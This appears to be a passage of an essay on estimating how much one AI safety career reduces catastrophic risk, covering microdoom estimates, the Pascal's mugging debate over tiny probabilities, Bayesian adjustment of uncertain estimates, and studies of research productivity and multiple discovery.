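The modellers assumed that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant, then applied small discounts to reach 84 QARYs in one year. The corresponding student models gave 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day course for high school students that was only partly about AI safety.

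In the model, a $5,200 party could produce more research than $500,000 spent on a scientist because it slightly changes the interests of many people for years afterwards. The modellers started with a simple case in which 1% of attendees switch to relevant research for a 60-year career, which gave 180 QARYs. Weighting people by their jobs raised this to 400, mostly because of the professors. Replacing the 1% switch with a slight shift in everyone's topics, and valuing the topics separately, raised it to 2,100. Allowing for age, for people who leave AI and for the lower value of later research cut it to 150.

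The modellers estimated those changes by asking people who run such programmes, then adjusting the answers for consistency. They admitted that this was "not a robust method" for such an important input, and recommended comparing participants' research before and after the programme with a control group's. They called their assumptions in general first-pass guesses.

They also valued research one year from now 20% less than research today, arguing that a safety topic that starts a year earlier attracts more people later. At that rate, one year of research now is worth as much as six years of research done eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers can study more advanced systems, one year of research now is worth only 0.23 of a year done eight years from now. The choice between these two assumptions changes the value of training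 students relative to professionals by a factor of about 26.

The unit is practical because an organisation can count how many participants become researchers and record what they work on. It excludes politicians, lobbyists and everyone else who doesn't produce research. The modellers didn't convert QARYs into a reduction in risk, since that would need strong assumptions about how much research lowers it, such as the reduction from each doubling of research. If the risk is 5%, each doubling removes 5% of it, and a QARY counts as one of the 15,000 research years in the 2026 estimate, then one QARY averts 0.24 microdooms and the scientist's 84 QARYs avert about 20. If each doubling removes only 0.5% of the risk, the 84 QARYs avert about 2.

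### Where the differences come from

| Calculation | Basis | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and Dewey | Invented inputs: 10% risk, 10% per doubling, 5,000 workers | 2.9 |
| Taylor, average | Invented chance of misalignment and field size | 20 |
| Taylor, corrected to marginal | The same, if half the field achieves 70% as much | 8 |
| *The impact you might have working on AI safety* | Default speed-up, invented dates | 200 |
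| Jurkovic, logarithmic | Published, 350 workers | 49 |
| Jurkovic, logarithmic | Updated to 1,100 workers | 16 |
| Jurkovic, linear | Published | 10 |
| Jurkovic, Pareto | Published; average impact | Median 31, mean 286 |
| Hazem | Stated inputs | 0.02 |
| Hazem | Published total of $13.6 million | 0.04 |
| Hazem | Stated inputs, with a 25% risk | 0.6 |
| Center for AI Safety | One scientist for one year; invented conversion from QARYs | 20 |

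Jurkovic's estimate of 49 microdooms is about 2,700 times the 0.018 implied by the stated inputs of the 2026 calculation. Three differences explain the whole gap. Each doubling of the field's effort averts 1.2 percentage points of risk in Jurkovic's model and 0.0375 (5% of 0.75%) in the 2026 model, a factor of 32. A newcomer supplies 1/350 of the field's effort in Jurkovic's model and about 1/8,800 in the 2026 model, a factor of 25. The 2026 model also allows for replacement, which Jurkovic left out, and this lowers its estimate by a further factor of 3.3.

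The estimates therefore differ most in the value of a doubling, and correcting the mistaken 0.75% removes most of that difference. With a 25% risk, a 5% reduction per doubling is worth 1.25 percentage points, close to Jurkovic's 1.2. The remaining factor of about 80 comes from comparing an average worker in a field of 350 with a beginner who has less than four years to work and is mostly replaceable, so both estimates could be right for the person they describe.

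However, the agreement on 1.2 points is weak evidence, because neither figure came from data. The value of a doubling is the risk multiplied by the share of it that the doubling removes. Forecasters have made many estimates of the risk, though they disagree by a factor of more than 60, but nobody has measured the share. Hazem took his default share from the comment on Taylor's table, which had mentioned 5 to 10% only as a hypothetical. He said that he couldn't find any other framework and that this was the input he was least confident about. If the true share were 0.1%, his result would be 50 times smaller.

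The effect of the field's growth on risk would be very hard to measure, even with good records. By McAleese's figures, the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about one and a half doublings. If each doubling reduces risk by a relative 5%, this growth should have reduced a 10% risk to about 9.3%. Forecasts of the risk differ from one another by far more than that, and they change for many other reasons, such as the release of a new AI system.

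In a September 2025 discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel pointed out that estimates in this field also go out of date quickly. Research topics go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell can wait much longer for evidence. One study it relies on took eight years, by Zabel's account, which is longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

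A person who has no intuition about doublings can estimate how much lower the risk would be if 100,000 people worked on safety instead of 1,100, which is 6.5 doublings. The table gives the reduction per doubling that each answer implies, and how much one more worker would reduce the risk if it is currently 5%.

| Reduction in risk with 100,000 workers | Reduction per doubling | Microdooms averted by the next worker |
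|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.5 |
| 30% | 5.3% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 7 |
| 90% | 30% | 23 |

These figures assume a full career at average productivity and a field of its present size. They don't subtract what someone else would have achieved in the same job. If the field grows tenfold before the danger arrives, and each doubling still removes the same share of the risk, an additional worker would reduce the risk by less than a tenth as much as one would today.

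## Whether a very small chance is worth acting on

Even the highest published estimate of one career's effect, nearly 300 microdooms, is less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The expected value is large only because so many lives are at stake, and some people think it is a mistake to act on such a small chance for that reason. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff leads to an absurd choice.

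### The mugger's arithmetic

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

The stranger's threat to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets money is almost certainly empty. But the number takes only a few symbols to write, and on formal versions of Occam's razor a claim with a short description can't have an unimaginably small probability. The stranger can therefore raise the stakes much faster than his listener can lower the odds. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why, and he worried about an AI system that simply multiplied the probability by the stakes. One reader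 answered that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might equally well kill the people if he did get the money. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake that slight imbalance is enough to favor paying.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with a bribe. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to repay the money 2,000 times over, but Pascal declines because a man who promises 20,000 livres is much less likely to pay than one who promises 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep a promise of any size. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the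 wallet.

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal's mistake may be that he agrees to a probability before he hears the prize, which lets the mugger name a prize large enough to make up for it. This can't happen with a safety career if one counts only the lives of people alive today, because nobody can raise the world's population to offset a low probability. With 8 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving everyone is worth less than a millionth of a life.

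### The chance of changing the outcome

Whether AI safety work resembles a Pascal's mugging, in which someone is asked to act on a tiny chance of a huge payoff, depends on the chance that the work prevents a catastrophe. Some people defend the work by saying that catastrophe is likely, but that is a different probability. One writer illustrated the difference with a story in April 2026. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet, and you think he is almost certainly lying. He objects that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50%, but the chance that giving him your wallet changes how the coin lands is still tiny.

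The writer thought a safety worker's chance of averting catastrophe was high enough to act on anyway, because the outcome is still unsettled and almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. These connections are weak evidence, because influence has to pass through every link. If each of four links has a 1 in 20 chance of passing it on, the whole chain has about a 6 in a million chance. At 1 in 100 per link, the chance is 1 in 100 million.

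A reader complained that the story attacked a straw man, since everyone he knew who wouldn't donate to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. The writer said whether that chance is too low was the right thing to argue about. Another reader asked how large the chance has to be to justify a whole career and not just an easy precaution such as wearing a seat belt.

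Others asked whether voting or cancer research would also count as a Pascal's mugging. Someone answered that neither compares well with AI safety, where it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether you have. They said that voters help keep democracy working whoever wins, and that cancer researchers make several real breakthroughs a year. Another person replied that people who might avert a catastrophe might also cause one, and the writer agreed that the calculation should include both chances. If a career has a 3 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in a million chance of causing one, it averts two microdooms on net.

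### Where one in a million falls

Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argued that people routinely and sensibly act on chances of one in a million. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and by his estimate fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped these precautions would very probably land safely, yet nobody thinks it is foolish to take them. Lewis makes the same point about building inspectors, voters and astronomers who look for asteroids. He puts the chance of a planet-killing impact at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

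Whether a chance counts as tiny depends on how one divides it up. Lewis estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury. Someone who did this every day for 70 years would have a nearly one in five chance of being injured. He therefore suggests taking a risk seriously if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

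One of his readers used seat belts to argue the opposite. The chance of dying in a car crash is about 1% over a lifetime, and wearing a belt consistently reduces it noticeably. Someone who added up the chances over their whole life, then ignored any total below 1 in 1,000, might still wear a belt. They would not go into AI safety, because extinction can happen only once and a career isn't a series of independent attempts to prevent it. The reader thought it plausible that the average safety worker's chance of preventing extinction was above one in a million, but wasn't sure.

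Older proposed cut-offs were higher than Lewis's. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Buffon ignored chances below 1 in 10,000, which he took to be a 56-year-old's chance of dying on a given day. Condorcet's cut-off was 1 in 144,768.

| Chance in a million | Example |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Dying in a car crash, over a lifetime |
| 100 | Buffon's cut-off |
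| 8 | Injury from crossing one road without looking |
| 7 | Condorcet's cut-off |
| 1 | Lewis's threshold; one New Hampshire vote deciding the 2016 election |
| 0.1 to 1 | A planet-killing asteroid, per century |
| 0.0000000001 | Bostrom's mugger keeping his promise |

A career that averts three microdooms has a chance of success above Lewis's threshold but below the two older ones. It is also 30 billion times more likely to succeed than the mugger is to keep his promise. But a vote takes an hour and a career takes about 80,000 hours, so the comparison with voting shows only that a one-in-a-million chance isn't too small to count. Whether it is large enough to justify a career depends on what else the person could do with the time.

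Several of Lewis's readers thought he had misread the worry. Estimates for votes and asteroids rest on data, whereas a safety worker's estimate comes from multiplying a few guesses, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. They thought people distrust the resulting figure because it is more or less invented as well as small. Lewis preferred to allow for this by lowering the estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then taking the lowered figure at face value.

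### What every consistent rule costs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that any general rule for such choices has an unpleasant consequence. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the chance, and keeps making offers on the same terms. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that would give 10^50,000 years but works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

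There are three ways to respond:

- *Recklessness* means accepting that, for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, some larger prize at that probability would be better.
- *Timidity* means refusing some trade that lowers the probability slightly, no matter how much larger the new prize is.
- *Non-transitivity* means holding that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

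The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for reckless people. It pays 2 units of value with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and reckless people must rank the gamble above every prize it can pay. They must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good.

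Timidity also has odd results. People usually justify it by saying that value has an upper limit. If so, helping hundreds of millions of poor people might be nearly worthless because life in distant galaxies went so well long ago that the universe is already close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to accept, and they aren't inclined to give up transitivity either.

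Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* supports the reckless view, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one life or on research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy lives exist in the far future. He admits that choosing the research feels wrong, but thinks that intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. His arguments for fanaticism don't assume that people should maximise expected value. He argues, for example, that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let present choices depend on events in ancient Egypt that those choices don't affect.

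The dispute over fanaticism concerns prizes that can grow without limit, so someone who counts only present lives can accept or refuse a safety career without settling it. Suppose the choice is between saving 100 people for certain and a 3 in a million chance of saving all 8 billion. About 12,700 trades, each cutting the probability by 0.1%, would lead from the first option to the second. But each trade would add only 0.14% to the number of people saved, whereas the devil's trades add 900%. A person can refuse a gain that small out of ordinary caution, and accepting it doesn't commit them to paying the mugger.

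Caution has a drawback, though. Someone who values rescues by the square root of the number saved would choose the 100 people, but would also have to say that saving four people is only twice as good as saving one.

### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

Bradley Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. This rule lets them refuse Pascal's mugger, who promises a vast reward that he is very unlikely to deliver. But it is hard to say which probabilities count as small, because any event can be divided into many less likely ones. Ten happy years could go in countless different ways, each with a probability below any cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas point out that somebody who ignored all of them would see no value in a 50% chance of ten happy years. Extinction raises the same problem, because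 its probability this century is above the cut-off but falls below it when divided into specific cases, such as an asteroid strike on a given day in 2055.

A more careful rule, tail discounting, ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. It doesn't depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Kosonen argues that it wouldn't ignore extinction either, because there are reasonable chances of something better and of something worse, such as a future with more suffering than happiness.

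But tail discounting gives strange results near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 in a million, a 10.1 in a million chance of saving one person beats a 9.9 in a million chance of saving everybody. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with context doesn't help. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that people who ignore small chances are vulnerable to money pumps, series of individually attractive choices that add up to a sure loss.

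The simplest test of a cut-off is to apply it to many people. Suppose the cut-off is again 10 in a million, and each of 1,000 people could avert three microdooms. Each treats their own chance as zero and doesn't act. Together they would have lowered the risk by 3,000 in a million, which is 300 times the cut-off and equal to 24 million present lives in expectation. In Kosonen's version, an asteroid is approaching and there are many cheap defences, each with a very low chance of working. Launching them all would almost certainly stop it, but people who ignore small chances would launch none. She suggests that people should ask whether the group's chance is large enough to count.

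A reader of the summary objected that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to consider the group's chance, because the other 999 people will act the same either way and one person controls only the difference between their own options. That is a fair reply for a lone worker, but it doesn't help a foundation deciding whether to hire all 1,000. Approving them as one programme lowers the risk by 0.3 percentage points, but if the foundation applies the cut-off to each application separately, it rejects everyone. The foundation can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the sum of its own decisions, as the reader with the seat belts proposed for individuals. The 1,000 separate workers can't, because each makes only one of the decisions.

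Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for treating some probabilities as zero. Evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probability of a very unlikely event, so there may be no good grounds for choosing 1 in 10^15 over zero. This is a stronger reason for dismissing the mugger's offer than for dismissing a safety career. In the earlier example, the estimate of 12 in a million for one research result came from steps with probabilities between 1% and 30%, and people have at least some evidence about steps of that size.

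### Present lives and astronomical numbers

Two arguments for safety work start from a small probability. One is based on the people alive now, at 8,000 expected lives per microdoom, and the other on everyone who might ever live if humanity survives.

According to the summary of Kosonen's paper, $10,000 spent on malaria prevention saves 2.5 lives, and $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the safety money saves 0.8 lives, fewer than malaria prevention. If future people also count, and humanity lasts another 87,000 years with 11 billion people at a time, about 12 trillion people are still to come, and the safety money saves 1,200 lives. However, the 1 in 10 billion figure assumes that the risk of extinction from AI this century is only 0.1%, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of it. With a 5% risk,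 the safety money saves 40 lives among people alive today alone, more than malaria prevention.

One much higher estimate is that 10^36 people could eventually live in the Milky Way, which makes a microdoom worth 10^30 lives. At that scale, almost any chance of saving the future is enough to justify acting. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint. The stranger claims no magical powers and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. If buying the pint had a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving that future, it would be worth a million lives. *AI risk is not a Pascal’s wager* dismisses this kind of reasoning because people can think sensibly about chances of 1 in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves around 1 in a billion.

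The philosopher David Thorstad has raised several objections to the astronomical figures. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he asks what happens if the danger continues. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the chance of extinction be r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk r is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Eliminating only this century's risk raises it to five. If r is 1%, doing the same raises it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century's worth in both cases, so a greater danger doesn't make the work more valuable.

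If the risk is 20% every century, lowering this century's risk by one in a million adds an expected five millionths of a century to humanity's future. With 11 billion people living 80 years each, that is about 70,000 lives, which is nine times the figure for present lives alone but far below 10^30.

The value becomes astronomical only if the risk soon falls very low and stays there, an idea known as the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence for such a fall. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he adds that some published calculations treat a small improvement in the odds of surviving for a billion years as a modest achievement. Yet even a one in a million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk below about 1 in 700,000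 per century. He also criticises these calculations for leaving out dangers other than the one under study and for assuming that the population will grow to fill the available room.

A defender can reply that nobody should be certain the risk will stay high. If there is even a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million, the expected number of future lives is still about 140 trillion. The arithmetic is valid, but it multiplies one person's small chance of averting a catastrophe by a small chance that the long future exists. The more an argument depends on multiplying small chances like these, the more it resembles Pascal's mugging.

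None of Thorstad's objections affects the argument from present lives, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about later centuries. If the estimate of three microdooms is right, averting them would still save about 24,000 lives in expectation.

### Adjusting an uncertain estimate

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticised donors who act on expected value estimates based mostly on guesses. In his experience, the longer GiveWell examined an estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness, the more unwarranted optimism it found. He argued that people should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what they believed before seeing it, and give less reliable estimates less weight.

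The adjustment is easiest to follow in powers of ten. Let 0 stand for a typical project, 1 for a project ten times as good, and 4 for one 10,000 times as good. Suppose projects follow a bell curve on this scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them are between a tenth as good as the typical project and ten times as good. Somebody estimates a new project at 4, using a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. Then

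adjusted value = 4 × 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.8

and 10 to the power of 0.8 is about 6. The claimed advantage of 10,000 times shrinks to about 6 times.

A modest claim with good evidence can therefore rank above a spectacular one. If a malaria charity has an estimated value of 1 and an error of only 0.3 (both numbers are invented), its adjusted value is 0.92, which makes it about 8 times as valuable as the typical project. That is higher than the adjusted value of the project that looked 1,000 times better.

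The figure of 6 is a median, and, as with the earlier chains of guesses, the mean is higher. The new project's expected value is about 53 times the value of a typical project, but the expected value of a project picked at random is also about 14 times that. The new project's expected value is therefore a little under 4 times a random project's, so the original claim still fails after allowing for the skew.

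James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will tend to disappoint, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Suppose ten projects are equally good and the error on each estimate is again two powers of ten. The best-looking project will typically appear about 1,200 times better than it is. Someone who compares ten careers and chooses the one with the highest estimate in microdooms should expect the same kind of disappointment. Smith and Winkler's remedy is also to combine the estimates with a prior.

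The main reply to Karnofsky is that the answer depends on the prior, and nobody knows which prior is right for work on existential risk. In the table, the estimate stays at 4 and the error at 2.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Adjusted value | Advantage over a typical project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6 times |
| 2 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2.8 | 590 times |

A prior based on charities that deliver similar health services would be narrow, while one based on scientific research would be wider, since a few discoveries have done enormous good. The prior's shape matters too, because a bell curve makes extreme successes very rare. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 is 10,000 times as good as the rest, and that such a project gets a very high estimate half the time, while ordinary ones get it 5% of the time. A project with a very high estimate then has only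 about a 1% chance of being exceptional, but its expected value is still about 100 times that of an ordinary project.

Another reply is that the adjustment may count the same doubts twice. Someone who started with a sceptical view of the whole subject, and raised their estimate to three microdooms only as far as the evidence allowed, has already included a prior. The adjustment is for people who took their estimate straight from a formula.

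The adjustment also doesn't stop a mugger unless the error grows with the claim. With the error fixed at 2, a promise of 10^100 still comes out at 10^20. Karnofsky answers that wilder claims should be given wider errors. If the error is always as large as the claim and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, all measured in powers of ten, a claim of 10^x is adjusted to 10^(x ÷ (1 + x²)). The mugger then does worse the more he promises, since a claim of 10 times becomes about 3 times, 10,000 times becomes 1.7, and 10 billion times becomes 1.3.

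An estimate for a safety career could plausibly be off by a factor of 100, since published estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, though partly because they describe different people. With the original prior, better evidence that reduced the error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 would raise the adjusted advantage from 6 times to 100 times, even if the estimate stayed the same.

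## What research careers show about the importance of individuals

Estimates of a safety career's value depend on guesses about how much one researcher achieves and how much of that someone else would have done anyway. AI safety is too young to have many finished careers to check those guesses against. Older sciences have publication records going back generations, and economists have used some of them to study what happens to a field when a leading researcher dies.

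### How unequal research output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed an inverse-square rule for scientific publishing. For every 100 authors in a field who publish only one paper, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three and one publishes ten. The rule implies that about 60% of authors publish only once. If nobody publishes more than 100 papers, authors average 3.2 papers each, and the 6% with ten or more write about 45% of all papers.

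Most later studies have found less inequality than Lotka's rule predicts. *Productivity differences, fields of learning, and Lotka's law* (Kyvik, 1989) counted the publications of tenured staff at Norwegian universities. About 20% of the staff produced half the output, and the more productive half produced almost 85%. Inequality was about the same in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. Adjusting for the type of publication and the number of authors made no real difference.

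| Tenured staff | Share of output | Output per person (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Next 30% | 35% | 1.2 |
| Bottom 50% | 15% | 0.3 |

A member of the top fifth therefore publishes about eight times as much as a member of the bottom half. This is much less skewed than Jurkovic's Pareto model, in which the top tenth do 90% of the good. But Kyvik's sample leaves out people who never got tenure, many of whom probably published little, so output is likely more unequal among everyone who starts a research career.

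A count of papers is also a poor guide to their value. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. Over their careers, they published between 12 and 1,380 papers each and received between 120 and 72,122 citations. Citations are an imperfect measure too, since a safety paper can be cited hundreds of times without changing how any developer builds a system. Neither count includes advice to colleagues or research that AI companies keep private.

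### What the inequality means for a newcomer

A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few cases account for most of the total. Taylor's table uses the mean as its estimate for a newcomer to a field with this distribution, but most newcomers will contribute less. If output follows a lognormal curve with roughly the shares Kyvik reported, the median researcher produces 60 to 70% of the mean, and about two thirds of researchers produce less than the mean.

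Impact may well be more skewed than output. If the average value of a researcher's papers varies as much as the number of papers, and independently of it, the median researcher achieves about 40% of the mean. For a newcomer who would avert 49 microdooms on average, as in Jurkovic's logarithmic model, the median would then be about 20, rather than the 5 implied by the Pareto model.

The mean is the right estimate for a newcomer only until there is evidence of fit. In Kyvik's data, the top half of researchers average 1.7 times the mean and the bottom half 0.3 times. Suppose a newcomer's best alternative career is worth 0.6 on the same scale. Staying in research regardless of fit is worth 1 on average. A newcomer who quickly finds out which half they belong to, and leaves if it is the bottom half, has an even chance of 1.7 or 0.6. That averages 1.15, so the option to leave makes research more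 worth trying.

This works only if early results predict later ones well. Suppose an early signal puts people in the correct half 70% of the time. Those it puts in the bottom half then have a 30% chance of belonging in the top half. Their expected output is 0.72, which is still better than the alternative, so they should stay. In this example, the signal has to be right about 79% of the time before a bad result is a good reason to leave.

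It is hard to know whether any signal in AI safety is that accurate. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) included winners of early-career prizes in its list of elite scientists whether or not they stayed productive, which at least allows for the possibility that early promise can fade. The people who joined the MATS fellowship in summer 2022 have had only about four years to show what they can do. Even a strong correlation between early and late success would overstate how well the early signal measures ability, because a prize or fellowship brings money and good colleagues, which help the winner succeed later.

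Testing one's fit also takes time, and people who expect AI to transform research soon may not have much. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd said that exploring options and building skills matter less when the time horizon is shorter, but that everyone should still plan over at least five or ten years. For example, he thought that if a year's training made someone 20% more productive, the extra output would make up for the year spent training in four or five years.

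If a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, they need five more years of work to make up for the lost year. A person with five years left, including the training year, would get 4.8 years' worth of work done by training first, compared with 5 by starting at once. But Todd also expects people who work on AI to have the most impact in the years just before and after artificial general intelligence arrives. If the fifth year counts three times as much as each of the others, training is slightly better, with the equivalent of 7.2 years of work compared with 7.

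### Discoveries that several people make

Even an excellent researcher adds little by finding something somebody else is about to find. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as Brian Potter recounts in a passage reproduced by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). The companies that owned the two inventors' rights spent millions of dollars on the dispute before Bell's side won in 1879. Although being first was worth a fortune to Bell, the few hours between the filings made almost no difference to people who wanted a telephone.

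Many discoveries have been made independently by more than one person. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists Darwin and Wallace on natural selection, and rival claims to the light bulb from Thomas Edison in the United States, Joseph Swan in Britain and Alexander Lodygin in Russia. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" listed 148 cases. Critics attacked it for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The list also can't show how common independent discovery is, because 148 cases would be a large share of 500 important discoveries but a tiny share of 50,000.

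The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", meaning that several people would make them independently, and that the ones made only once need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again. In a follow-up, Merton (1963) remarked that historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly noticed the same phenomenon.

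Merton's claim is hard to test, because publishing a discovery usually stops other people from looking for it. If only one person made a discovery, perhaps nobody else could have, or perhaps others stopped looking when they read about it. Cavendish's case is informative because he didn't publish.

Later researchers looked for statistical patterns in the lists. Kelly (2010) describes how the psychologist Dean Simonton analysed Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found that inventors looked nearly interchangeable. But interchangeable inventors don't make a discovery inevitable. Suppose that chance alone decides who solves each problem, and that an average of one person per problem would solve it if nobody stopped looking. The number of solvers then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events:

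- Nobody solves 37% of the problems.
- One person solves 37%.
- Two or more people independently solve 26%.

In this example, 42% of the discoveries are multiples, yet 37% of the problems remain unsolved. Expanding the field by 10% would cut the unsolved share to 33%. If a newcomer solves a problem, there is a 37% chance that nobody else would have. So extra researchers can be quite useful even when many discoveries are multiples.

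If other people will eventually make the same discovery, its value is the value of having it sooner. For a safety method, that depends on whether the danger arrives before somebody else finds the method. Let h be the yearly rate at which the dangerous system might arrive, and λ the yearly rate at which others might make the discovery. If both rates are constant, then

P(the danger arrives first) = h ÷ (h + λ)

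This is the share of the method's protective value that depends on the original discoverer. The table uses an invented 5% rate for the danger.

| Average wait for rediscovery | Share that depends on the discoverer |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 50% |
| 10 years | 33% |
| 2 years | 9% |
| 1 month | 0.4% |
| 1 week | 0.1% |

In the earlier example of a research result, the chance that nobody else would find it in time was 10%, which is about right for a two-year lead. The formula leaves out one benefit of an early discovery, that other people can build on it sooner.

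### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Productive scientists tend to work together, so it is hard to tell whether a star makes colleagues more productive or just attracts productive ones. A sudden death helps to separate the two explanations because it removes the star for reasons unrelated to the colleagues' work. *Superstar Extinction*, by Azoulay and coauthors, started with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. The study excluded 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death, which left 112.

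The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each on the staff of American medical schools. The economists matched these coauthors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators were still alive, and compared the two groups before and after the star's death. The bereaved coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. Across 47 people, that equals the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own.

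The loss was larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for coauthors of heavily cited stars. It was no larger when the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace. MIT News reported, based on an earlier version of the study, that the decline began several years after the death.

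These results make a star look indispensable to close colleagues, but they don't show whether the whole field suffers, because other people may take over the work. The 2019 study by Azoulay and colleagues tested this with the deaths of 452 stars between 1975 and 2003, including deaths after long illnesses. The economists used software that compares articles by subject matter to define 3,076 small subfields around the dead stars' recent papers. For comparison, they defined 31,142 similar subfields around living stars' papers.

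| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the star's own | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| Total | +5.2% (could be due to chance) |

Former collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so a one-fifth drop in their output reduced the total by about 2%. Increased output from everyone else added nearly 8%. Within five years of the death, the newcomers' extra work had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

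Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and they tended not to build on the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. But outsiders entered less often where the star's former collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

So part of what a leading scientist appears to contribute may be work that others would do if the leader weren't there. This doesn't mean a star's career adds nothing, because the counts leave out the star's own papers, and a subfield's total output could have fallen even though everyone else's rose slightly. The typical star died at 61, after publishing more than 100 papers, so the study compares fields that lose a leader late in that person's career with fields that keep theirs. A student choosing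 a career needs to know how a field would differ if they never entered it.

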